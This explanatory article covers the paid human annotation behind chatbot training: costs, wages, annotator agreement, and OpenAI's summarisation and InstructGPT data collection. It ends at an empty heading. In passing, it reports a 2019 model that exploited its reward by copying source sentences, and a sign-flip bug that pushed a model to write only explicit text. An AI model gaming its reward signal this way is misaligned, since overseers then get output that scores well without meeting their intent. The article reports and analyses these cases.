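# The human labour behind instruction-following and preference data for chatbots

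## What annotators are asked to do, and how the cost adds up

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude follow instructions largely because people wrote, ranked, labelled and corrected text to teach them to. These people are generally called annotators, though companies also call them labelers, raters, crowdworkers or trainers. Some volunteer, but most are paid, working either through online marketplaces for small jobs or for vendors, firms that recruit annotators and sell their work to AI developers. Annotators produce two broad kinds of data. Instruction-following data shows a model how to respond to a request, and preference data records which responses people like better.

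Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on the platforms where Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collects human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Paying for that much human time is expensive, and since 2019 the expense has strongly influenced which kinds of data developers collect.

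### From continuing text to answering a request

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In a stage called pretraining, developers use an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the internet, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Formally, pretraining minimises the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the collection. The resulting model has a wide command of language and facts.

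That formula doesn't refer to a user. Suppose someone types, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do?" On the internet, a helpful reply might follow those words, but so might a second complaint, a joke about earplugs, or the next entry in a list of common questions. A model with only pretraining may produce any of these. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this problem "objective mismatch". Developers trained the model to capture the statistics of language, while the user wants help with the dog. Developers can't train directly on most user goals because nobody can write the formula for them. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants something funny.

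Supervised fine-tuning relies on imitation because there is no formula for a good answer. Annotators write good answers to a set of requests, and developers continue training the model on them with much the same next-token objective as before. The model learns to answer requests in the tone and layout of the examples, but it isn't given a standard for telling a good answer from a mediocre one. A person also has to write each additional example.

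A reward model supplies a rough version of that standard. It is a second model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. If the reward model gives the answers scores a and b, the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

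Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on annotators' choices scores the chatbot's new answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A few thousand human choices can thus influence millions of answers that no annotator reads. But, as Chaudhari and colleagues stress, a reward model built on limited feedback can give badly wrong scores to answers unlike those in its training data. The chatbot will then drift towards answers that score too highly. Developers generally train a chatbot by imitation before they use RLHF.

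### Four kinds of work on one request

To write a demonstration, the annotator composes the whole answer. For a question about a neighbour's barking dog, the answer might be to speak to the neighbour first, keep a diary of the barking, and then take the diary to the local council. The annotator must know or look up the facts, choose what to leave out, and write clearly in the style the instructions specify.

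For a comparison, the annotator sees two model answers, one with the advice above and one with three paragraphs on why dogs bark. The annotator marks the first as better and perhaps adds a line of explanation. Some projects show more than two answers and ask for a ranking. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, one for each pair, so one careful reading produces several pieces of training data. Researchers first measured how many minutes a comparison saves over a demonstration in work on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles.

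Suppose the model suggests mixing sleeping tablets into the dog's food. An annotator who assigns safety labels marks that answer as harmful and selects a category, such as animal cruelty. Developers use these labels to train filters or to teach the chatbot what to avoid. Harmful answers may be rare in ordinary use, so annotators also red-team the model, which means they deliberately try to make it produce them. Anthropic's public description of its crowd work, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which is another term for red-teaming.

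A correction starts from an answer that is partly right. For example, the model gives sound advice about the diary but wrongly adds that the police must remove a dog after three complaints. The annotator deletes or rewrites that sentence, or describes what is wrong with it. A correction provides more information than a comparison because it locates the error, but it also requires more of the annotator, who has to notice the error.

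All four tasks start from the request about the dog, which somebody also had to write. A company with a popular chatbot can use what its users type, but other companies have to pay people to invent requests, which tend to be tidier than real ones. Even large projects still buy prompts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes several hundred workers at the data vendor Mercor who invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then listed the criteria that made it ideal (a rubric). Each task took hours.

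### The bill

The cost of any of this work follows from one identity:

cost = items × minutes per item × hourly rate × annotators per item, plus recruitment, screening, instructions, checking and discarded work

(with the minutes converted to hours). Take a project that wants 1,000 usable demonstrations. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Part of the bill | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
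| Writing | 1,000 answers × 15 minutes × $20 an hour × 1 writer | $5,000 |
| Screening | 30 applicants × a paid one-hour test at $20 | $600 |
| Instructions | 20 hours of staff time at $50 | $1,000 |
| Checking | 1,000 answers × 3 minutes × $20 an hour | $1,000 |
| Replacing discarded work | 250 further answers × 18 minutes × $20 an hour | $1,500 |
| Total | | $9,100 |

The last cost comes from rejected work. Checkers reject one answer in five, so the writers must produce 1,250 to get 1,000 usable ones. Each usable demonstration costs $9.10, although its writer earned $5. If the project instead bought 1,000 comparisons at three minutes each, the basic labour would cost $1,000 with one annotator per pair and $3,000 with three.

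*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises the cost of 5,000 hate-speech labels on TikTok comments, collected through the recruitment platform Prolific at £9 an hour: £18 for a test round, £54 for a pilot, £162 for the main work and £77.92 in platform fees. The total was about £312 ($416), or 8.3 cents a label. The price is low because the task is quick. Workers were paid £234 for 26 hours, or about 19 seconds per comment. Nearly a third of their pay was for the test and the pilot.

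Having several annotators label each item multiplies the labour cost. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers marked opinions in short texts at a cost of £0.41 per example, which covered fees and labels from three people.

The hourly rate varies more than any of the other terms. In early December 2026 the median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of a commercial job board. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering lawyers far more. At $400 an hour, the fifteen-minute answer in the table would cost $100 to write. Rates for similar work can also differ widely between vendors. For legal, medical and financial roles open to US residents,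 AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These figures are advertised rates, not records of what anyone earned.

Hiring cheaper annotators may not save money if their work needs more checking. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, which took one to two hours per hundred sentences. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per hundred sentences and local students $68.75, but the students were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

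### What the client pays and what the worker receives

On the Prolific bill, the client paid £312, of which the workers received £234 and the platform kept the remaining quarter. Anyone can work out this split because a marketplace publishes its fee. A vendor usually quotes the developer one price for finished work and settles wages separately with its annotators. The difference has to cover recruiting, managers, software and profit, so a contract's hourly price is a poor guide to what annotators earn.

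Workers paid per task bear the cost of slow items, which falls on the client or vendor when pay is hourly. Someone who receives $1 for a six-minute task earns $10 an hour only if tasks keep arriving, each takes six minutes, and the client accepts them all. The developer of Claude 2, released in 2023, used both forms of payment. According to the disclosures collected in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace received a price per task and "frequent bonuses", while those hired through the freelancing site Upwork earned "significantly above the minimum wage in California", but neither phrase gives an amount.

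*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites several older surveys of crowdwork that show how far the apparent wage can overstate the real one. In one, workers spent 18 unpaid minutes on tasks like searching for work for every hour of paid work. In another, the median wage on Mechanical Turk fell from $3.76 an hour to $2.83 once the researchers counted unpaid time. In a third, 94% of workers had ever had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. These figures describe general crowdwork before ChatGPT, and current rates for chatbot work are much higher, but paying per task still leaves the same time uncounted. Paying per task also rewards speed, which may add to the client's later costs for "checking" and "discarded work".

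### When annotators disagree

The agreement rate is how often two people judging the same item give the same verdict. With two options, two people who flipped coins would agree 50% of the time, so a rate of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

A simplified model shows how disagreement between annotators raises labour costs. Suppose one of two answers is better and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 90%, they agree 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three people is right 97% of the time. If p is 70%, they agree only 58% of the time, and the same vote is right 78% of the time. Reaching 97% would then take 21 annotators per item, at seven times the labour cost. Few projects would pay that much. They can instead write clearer instructions, hire more skilled people, drop the contested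 items, or accept noisy data.

Annotation by trained researchers is also expensive. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), at least two academics read each of 41 papers and recorded how its annotation was organised. Their entries matched 79.2% of the time. They discussed the disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. The staff time cost about €6,300, or more than €150 a paper.

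Some disagreement reflects real differences between people rather than error. Whether the answer about the dog should be warm or brisk depends on who is reading it, and people with different backgrounds differ more sharply over what counts as offensive. Díaz and colleagues endorse the view that such differences can be a valuable signal. The model above does not apply in these cases, because there is no right answer for a larger vote to converge on, and a majority vote discards the minority's opinion. Keeping that opinion in the data means paying for many annotators per item and recording who they are.

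### Why the figures are scarce

Most of the numbers needed to fill in the cost identity for a commercial chatbot are secret. The best record of this secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 points of disclosure. One point covers annotators' pay, location and protections. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI's entry for all three is "Not disclosed", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Anthropic described its standards for workers' wellbeing but gave no pay figures, and both companies scored zero on the point. A year earlier, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that only Stability AI had revealed wages among developers that acknowledged using outside data labour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted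 companies that agreed to submit a report has since fallen from 74% to 30%.

Anthropic says it withholds its sources of human-written data to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". This concern has some basis, since a rival who knew a company's spending, its hourly rate and the minutes per task could work out roughly how much data it had bought. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage firms from describing their training data, but this better explains why firms don't disclose their use of scraped books than why they don't disclose wages. Outsourcing probably contributes, since a developer that buys finished work from a vendor may not know what the annotators earn. A company that admits this still receives the relevant point in the index. Workers can rarely provide the missing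 information, because many do not know whose model they are training; 凤凰网 reported that managers at Mercor spoke only of "the client". Still, IBM received every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, including labour, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to.

Academic papers are more open, but unevenly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors reported the number of items annotated for 86% of the tasks, but explained how annotators were trained for under 19%. They often left out pay as well. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist to encourage such reporting, but it brought no clear jump in the details reported.

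Researchers who need a price therefore reuse an old one or estimate their own. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay the people who wrote pretraining text by multiplying writing time by minimum wages from 167 countries. This method values a 2,000-word blog post at $4. *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026) compares human preference data with data made by models. Its price for the human data is a 2022 figure of "at least $60K", which covers the annotators' labour but not overheads.

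## Summarisation projects, 2019 to 2021: timing a demonstration against a comparison

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI ran three projects to train language models to write summaries that people liked. Summaries made a good test case because a person can judge a short one in a few minutes, while no formula measures their quality well. The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. On summaries from the researchers' own feedback-trained model, it matched human judgements about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had to pay people to judge summaries instead, and in the process learned how to recruit and check annotators and how long each kind of data takes to produce. OpenAI later used much the same methods for its chatbots.

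### Buying labels from Scale AI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on two sorts of task. In the style tasks, annotators read a snippet of fiction with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. In the summary tasks, they read a Reddit post or a news article and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers offered four options because an annotator who has already read the text can judge extra options with little added effort. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) supports this on theoretical grounds, arguing that when human labels are scarce, it is often better to show more candidates per label, and that picking the best is much easier than ranking them all.

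The model learned style from relatively few human choices. After training on 5,000 choices, it wrote continuations that annotators preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. For summaries, the researchers bought up to 60,000 labels for each dataset.

Scale AI, a vendor, supplied the labels. OpenAI gave it instructions and about 100 worked examples, and Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators. When several of these annotators agreed on an answer, Scale used that question as a hidden test in the real work it sent to freelancers. It dropped those who did badly.

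OpenAI also wanted the answers quickly. The researchers believed that annotators should always judge the newest version of the model, so they collected labels during training. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule, and the system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for annotators. Scale had to rework its quality checks to keep up. By the time it identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should have collected labels in batches, with time to check each batch.

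Agreement was low. When choosing from four options on Reddit summaries, two annotators made the same choice 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator agreed only 38% of the time. The annotators therefore seem to have agreed more with each other than with the researchers who had written their instructions, although the margins of error are wide.

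The trained model's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Checking for copying is also quick, so an annotator who mostly did that could get through many items. Ziegler and colleagues failed to notice this in time, which they blamed partly on the rush.

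An earlier version of the project asked annotators to give ratings from 1 to 10 instead of choosing the best of four. In principle a rating carries more information than a choice, but ratings made annotators hard to check. Two good annotators could use the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before comparing them. Many scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the filter with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted as the model changed and annotators got used to its new output.

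The count of 60,000 labels also understates the human work. It leaves out answers to the hidden test questions and everything written by workers whom Scale later rejected, none of which the customer sees. Ziegler and colleagues note that this extra work can easily exceed the labels needed on a short project, though it was modest on their longer runs.

A coding error once reversed the training signal while the researchers were asleep. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving annotators a way to stop the training.

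### Paying by the hour

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models, this time collecting comparisons in large batches and dealing with annotators directly. They recruited through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons a person finished. They didn't publish the rate.

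New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of posts. For some posts, they got immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement, and later dismissed the weakest performers. Because speed counted, hourly pay reduced the pressure to rush but didn't remove it.

This work was slower than picking one of four summaries. Before seeing the post, an annotator wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed phrases that made sense only to someone who had read the post. The annotator then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers drew 10% to 20% of each person's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare annotators.

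The researchers labelled many pairs themselves before writing the instructions, and kept labelling some throughout the project to measure how often each annotator agreed with them. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements on video calls. Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes, not counting the researchers' own time.

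Agreement improved, though the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019 because annotators now chose between two options instead of four. On a subset that the researchers had labelled heavily, annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion could evidently settle much of the disagreement, but discussing all 64,832 pairs would have been very expensive.

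Of the 21 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. About 62% were women, and 85% had at least an undergraduate degree.

Annotators preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained with human comparisons, to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. These results showed that carefully collected, paid comparisons beat free demonstrations, but not which of the two a project should pay for. The demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had posted under their own stories, and they were often poor. A fair test would have required annotators to spend a similar number of hours writing good summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues called "prohibitively expensive".

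### One label or three

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how much agreement with the researchers improved when several people judged the same pair. On the pairs they tested, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. The majority would have reached 81% if the annotators had made independent errors and the researchers had always been right. But annotators can make the same mistake, and the researchers often disagreed among themselves, so they were not always right.

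Five percentage points for three times the labour is a poor return, and the project usually bought one label per pair to get through more pairs. A rough calculation supports the choice. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A verdict that matches the researchers' with probability p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about their view. That comes to 0.14 bits at 72% and 0.22 bits at 77%. Three annotators judging one pair thus provide about 0.22 bits, while the same three judging a pair each provide 0.43. The labour costs the same, because every annotator has to read a post either way.

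The project's other results fit this. Discarding low-confidence answers made the reward model worse, and removing annotators with poor agreement didn't help. A reward model learns from all the pairs together, so random errors on different pairs partly cancel out. But doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, cutting the pairs to a third would lower accuracy by less than two points, and cleaner labels might have made up the loss. The researchers didn't report training a reward model on three-person votes, so it's unclear whether cleaner labels would have been enough.

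More data also doesn't correct an error that most annotators share, such as the preference for copied sentences in 2019, and it helps little if the extra data is bad enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small, carefully labelled set brought almost no improvement. When the judgements are the final result rather than training data, no later stage averages out the noise. Ziegler and colleagues paid for three judgements per item when they compared finished models.

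### Minutes per summary

The missing test came a year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. They split each book into passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries until it had a single summary of the book. The researchers paid annotators by the hour and rehired many from the Reddit project. This time the same trained people wrote demonstrations and made comparisons, and the researchers timed both tasks.

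Reading a passage of the original text took about 2.5 minutes. Writing a summary took another 4 minutes, and comparing two summaries took 1.5.

| Type of data | Minutes each | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 9 |
| Comparison, one per reading | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 | 15 |
| Comparison, three per reading | 2.5 ÷ 3 + 1.5 = 2.3 | 26 |
| Comparison, three per reading, as measured | 1.8 | 33 |

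Comparisons save more time when the annotator makes several per reading. With one comparison per reading, a comparison takes about 40% less time than a demonstration. With three, it is almost three times as fast by calculation and more than three times as fast in practice. The extra speed in practice is probably because the annotator compares three summaries in all possible pairs, and so has to read three summaries rather than six. OpenAI extended this approach for InstructGPT and ChatGPT by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers at once.

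Labellers can't spread the time they spend reading a passage over several demonstrations as easily as over several comparisons. Wu and colleagues tried asking for several summaries of one passage at different lengths, but the summaries were too similar to be very useful.

A comparison carries much less information than a written summary can, but that information is about quality. Three summaries can be ranked in six orders, so comparing all three pairs yields at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, or 0.86 bits per comparison. A written summary of 128 tokens, each chosen from about 50,000 possibilities, could carry up to about 2,000 bits, but most of these record choices that hardly matter, such as "begins" rather than "starts". Comparisons also cover summaries the model itself wrote, including its characteristic mistakes.

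Wu and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons on passages from the openings of books, using a model with 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as imitating 10,000 demonstrations. But at the speeds in the table, the mixed data took roughly 690 hours of human work, while the 10,000 demonstrations took about 1,080.

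With twice as much data, the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat the one trained to imitate 20,000 demonstrations, and its data took around 1,380 hours of labour rather than 2,170. Additional demonstrations had begun to help less, while additional comparisons were still improving the model. The error bars cover chance variation in the final human ratings but not between repeated training runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. This was still much better evidence than the Reddit project had, because skilled annotators had written the demonstrations.

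### When comparisons are the better buy

None of these models learned from comparisons alone. Even the smallest mixture Wu and colleagues tested contained 5,000 demonstrations, and a team starting with no data faces a different choice.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided fixed budgets between demonstrations and preference data on four tasks, including summarising Reddit posts, for which they used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. They trained models directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. Below about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best share of preference data grew. On summaries, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Skipping demonstrations entirely worked badly, especially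 in mathematics, where the model first had to learn to write out its steps.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the prices. They found published prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference judgement, which are much closer together than Wu and colleagues' timings would suggest. These prices come from different tasks and suppliers, so they are a weak guide. But the conclusion held at most of the price ratios they simulated. Demonstrations were the better buy only on small budgets, or when they cost much less than comparisons.

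A reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons that trained it, so it is not obvious why using one should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations on the Reddit task. The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from less data and then use that judgement to narrow down how it writes. The advantage faded when the summaries were very short, as this explanation predicts. Comparisons should therefore be most useful where good answers are hard to write but easy to recognise.

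The annotator's time depends on the same condition. Suppose reading takes r minutes, writing w and comparing c, and the annotator makes k comparisons per reading. A comparison is then faster than a demonstration by a factor of

(r + w) / (r/k + c).

For short texts, where r is close to zero, the factor is w/c, or about 2.7 with Wu and colleagues' figures. As reading takes up more of the total time, the factor approaches k, so the advantage disappears if there is only one comparison per reading.

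For a whole book, comparing two summaries would take almost as long as writing one, because most of the time goes into reading. Annotators took over 12 hours on average to read a book and a little over an hour to write the summary. Making a single comparison instead would save at most about an hour out of 13. Three comparisons per reading would bring the time down to about four hours each, but all three would concern the same book. Wu and colleagues estimated that the labour used for 100,000 labels on parts of books would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

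The researchers spared annotators most of the reading by having the model do it. For the higher levels of a book, annotators judged a summary only against the shorter summaries below it, which the model had usually written. This kept each task short, but annotators could not see what the lower summaries had omitted or got wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. On average, the finished summaries were much worse than those written by people who had read the book.

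Fact-checking is harder to spread across several comparisons than reading the passage, because each answer makes its own claims. If we add an invented 10 minutes of checking per answer to the earlier passage timings, a demonstration takes 16.5 minutes, since the writer checks one answer, and a single comparison takes 24, since the annotator checks two. Comparing three answers in all three pairs takes about 12 minutes per comparison, which is still faster than writing a demonstration, but no longer much faster. Actual times vary widely even without long research. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* needed 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Fact-checking became a major part of the work in WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow, where annotators had to judge whether answers were true or well supported.

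All these calculations compare one kind of human work with another, but models can now make comparisons too, and for Reddit summaries they are far cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, beat the reference summaries 59% of the time after training on 10,000 of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, priced at $1.30 each. With model-made data at about 2 cents a pair, the figure reached 72% for no more than $1,000. The judge was a language model, which may favour machine-made data. The price of the human labels matters less. At 1.8 minutes each and $20 an hour, the 10,000 comparisons would have cost $6,000 instead of $13,000, but the model trained on them would still have scored 59%.

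## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: forty contractors and a set of rankings

OpenAI's summarisation annotators did one kind of task, but its next group handled whatever customers typed, including requests for short stories, advertisements, shopping lists and explanations of computer code. Their work turned GPT-3, which continued text fluently but often ignored instructions, into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the project in unusual detail, including how OpenAI chose the annotators, how much data it collected and how the annotators felt about the job, but omits what they were paid.

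OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that passes text from a customer's software to a model and returns the answer. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the API's default model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method later that year.

### Selecting the annotators

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Customers' requests could be offensive or politically charged, so applicants took a four-part test. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political material, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers checked how closely the flags and rankings matched their own. Applicants also wrote replies to a few sensitive requests that called for tact, which the researchers marked out of 7. Finally, they named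 the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could recognise it for many groups, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic criteria.

The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing, though the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. Two of the four parts therefore favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did.

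It isn't clear that the test made the team more consistent. Annotators who had passed it agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same suppliers, without testing them, to judge the finished models. Its members agreed 77% of the time. The two groups may have judged different answers, so the gap doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. The test was partly meant to find people who noticed offensive content.

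As in the Reddit project, the researchers trained the annotators, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small and full-time to make it easier to talk to everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* puts the human feedback for InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours. Among 40 people, that is an average of 500 hours each, or about twelve and a half full-time weeks.

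Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree, including 37% with a master's. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. In the Reddit project, almost half of the respondents were American.

The same 19 people were all glad to have done the job, and 18 found it enjoyable and engaging, although six also called it repetitive. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. These answers may make the project look better than it was, because they cover only about half the team and the people who handed out the work also asked the questions. They also don't show what the pay rate was, since people in Dhaka and Chicago may have different ideas of a fair wage.

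Press reports offer the best clue to the pay. According to Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power*, Alexej Savreux and other contractors who taught OpenAI's systems to give better answers earned from $15 an hour, without benefits. TechSpot attributes the account to NBC News, which interviewed two OpenAI contractors. Ouyang and colleagues thank Savreux by name as one of their annotators. But the press reports concern contract work for OpenAI in general, so $15 may not have been the rate for InstructGPT.

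### Why annotators had to write the requests

OpenAI paid people to invent requests because GPT-3's customers had learnt not to make them. The model only continued text, so these paying customers typed the start of a document and let it carry on. Ouyang and colleagues give an invented but typical example, a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy" with two names filled in and the number 3 left blank. Customers would send real instructions once a model could follow them, but OpenAI needed some beforehand to train it.

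Annotators wrote the first batch of prompts. Some were tasks they made up themselves, aiming for variety. Others were based on uses that companies had described in their API applications. To protect the applicants, one annotator first reduced the applications to vague task descriptions, and others then wrote prompts to fit. The remaining prompts each combined an instruction with several worked examples.

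OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it to customers for testing in early 2021. The researchers then used prompts that customers had written, but only those from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and had annotators delete personal information.

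The training prompts came from these sources:

| What the prompts were for | Written by annotators | Typed by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Annotators wrote 89% of the prompts for demonstrations, but customers provided 80% of those for rankings, without pay. The prompts in the last row needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. During reinforcement learning, the model answered each of these prompts about eight times, producing roughly 256,000 answers.

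The figure of 11,295 overstates how much writing the annotators did. Suppose an annotator writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and adds five tweets, each with a one-word label, positive or negative. The researchers could turn this into five training examples, each giving the model the instruction and four labelled tweets and asking it to label the fifth. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many separate instructions the 11,295 examples came from.

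Prompts written by annotators averaged 437 tokens, because many contained worked examples, but the answers to them averaged only 38, and half had 18 or fewer. Customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens, and the annotators' answers to them averaged 88. Customers' prompts therefore account for about 11% of the demonstrations but 22% of the answer text. Including examples set aside for checking the models, the answers came to about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of several novels.

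### The arithmetic of ranking

For the reward model, annotators read four to nine answers to the same prompt. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction. Then they ranked all the answers, with ties allowed.

A ranking of K answers settles every pair among them. Each answer can be paired with K − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

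K(K − 1) / 2.

Ranking four answers to a prompt gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers dropped ties. Ouyang and colleagues say there were an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. If that means ten pairs per prompt, there were about 330,000 comparisons, and a typical ranking had five answers.

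These comparisons contain less information than the same number collected separately could. If an annotator puts answer A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds no information. A ranking of K answers without ties carries at most log₂(K!) bits, where K! is the number of possible orders, while a separate comparison carries at most one bit. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so the 36 pairs from ranking them contain at most about 18.5 bits, as much as 18.5 separate comparisons could.

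Ranking still saves a lot of time. The table below uses invented timings of one minute to read a prompt and one minute to read each answer. It leaves out the time an annotator spends deciding on the order.

| Answers shown | Pairs | Most information, in bits | Minutes | Seconds per pair | Seconds per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5 | 50 | 65 |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 | 7 | 28 | 44 |
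| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 10 | 17 | 32 |

Ranking nine answers produces pairs almost eleven times as fast as making separate comparisons, and information between five and six times as fast. The real advantage was probably smaller, because sorting nine answers takes longer than sorting four, and people find it hard to keep nine texts in mind.

Errors in the 36 pairs are also correlated, because an annotator who misunderstands the request may get most of the pairs wrong, whereas 36 people judging one pair each would make different mistakes. All 36 pairs concern a single request, so they give the reward model no information about other kinds of request.

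When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs and the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the error over them. The error for a pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice. Grouping the pairs also saved computing, since the model had to process each answer only once.

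### What the data left out

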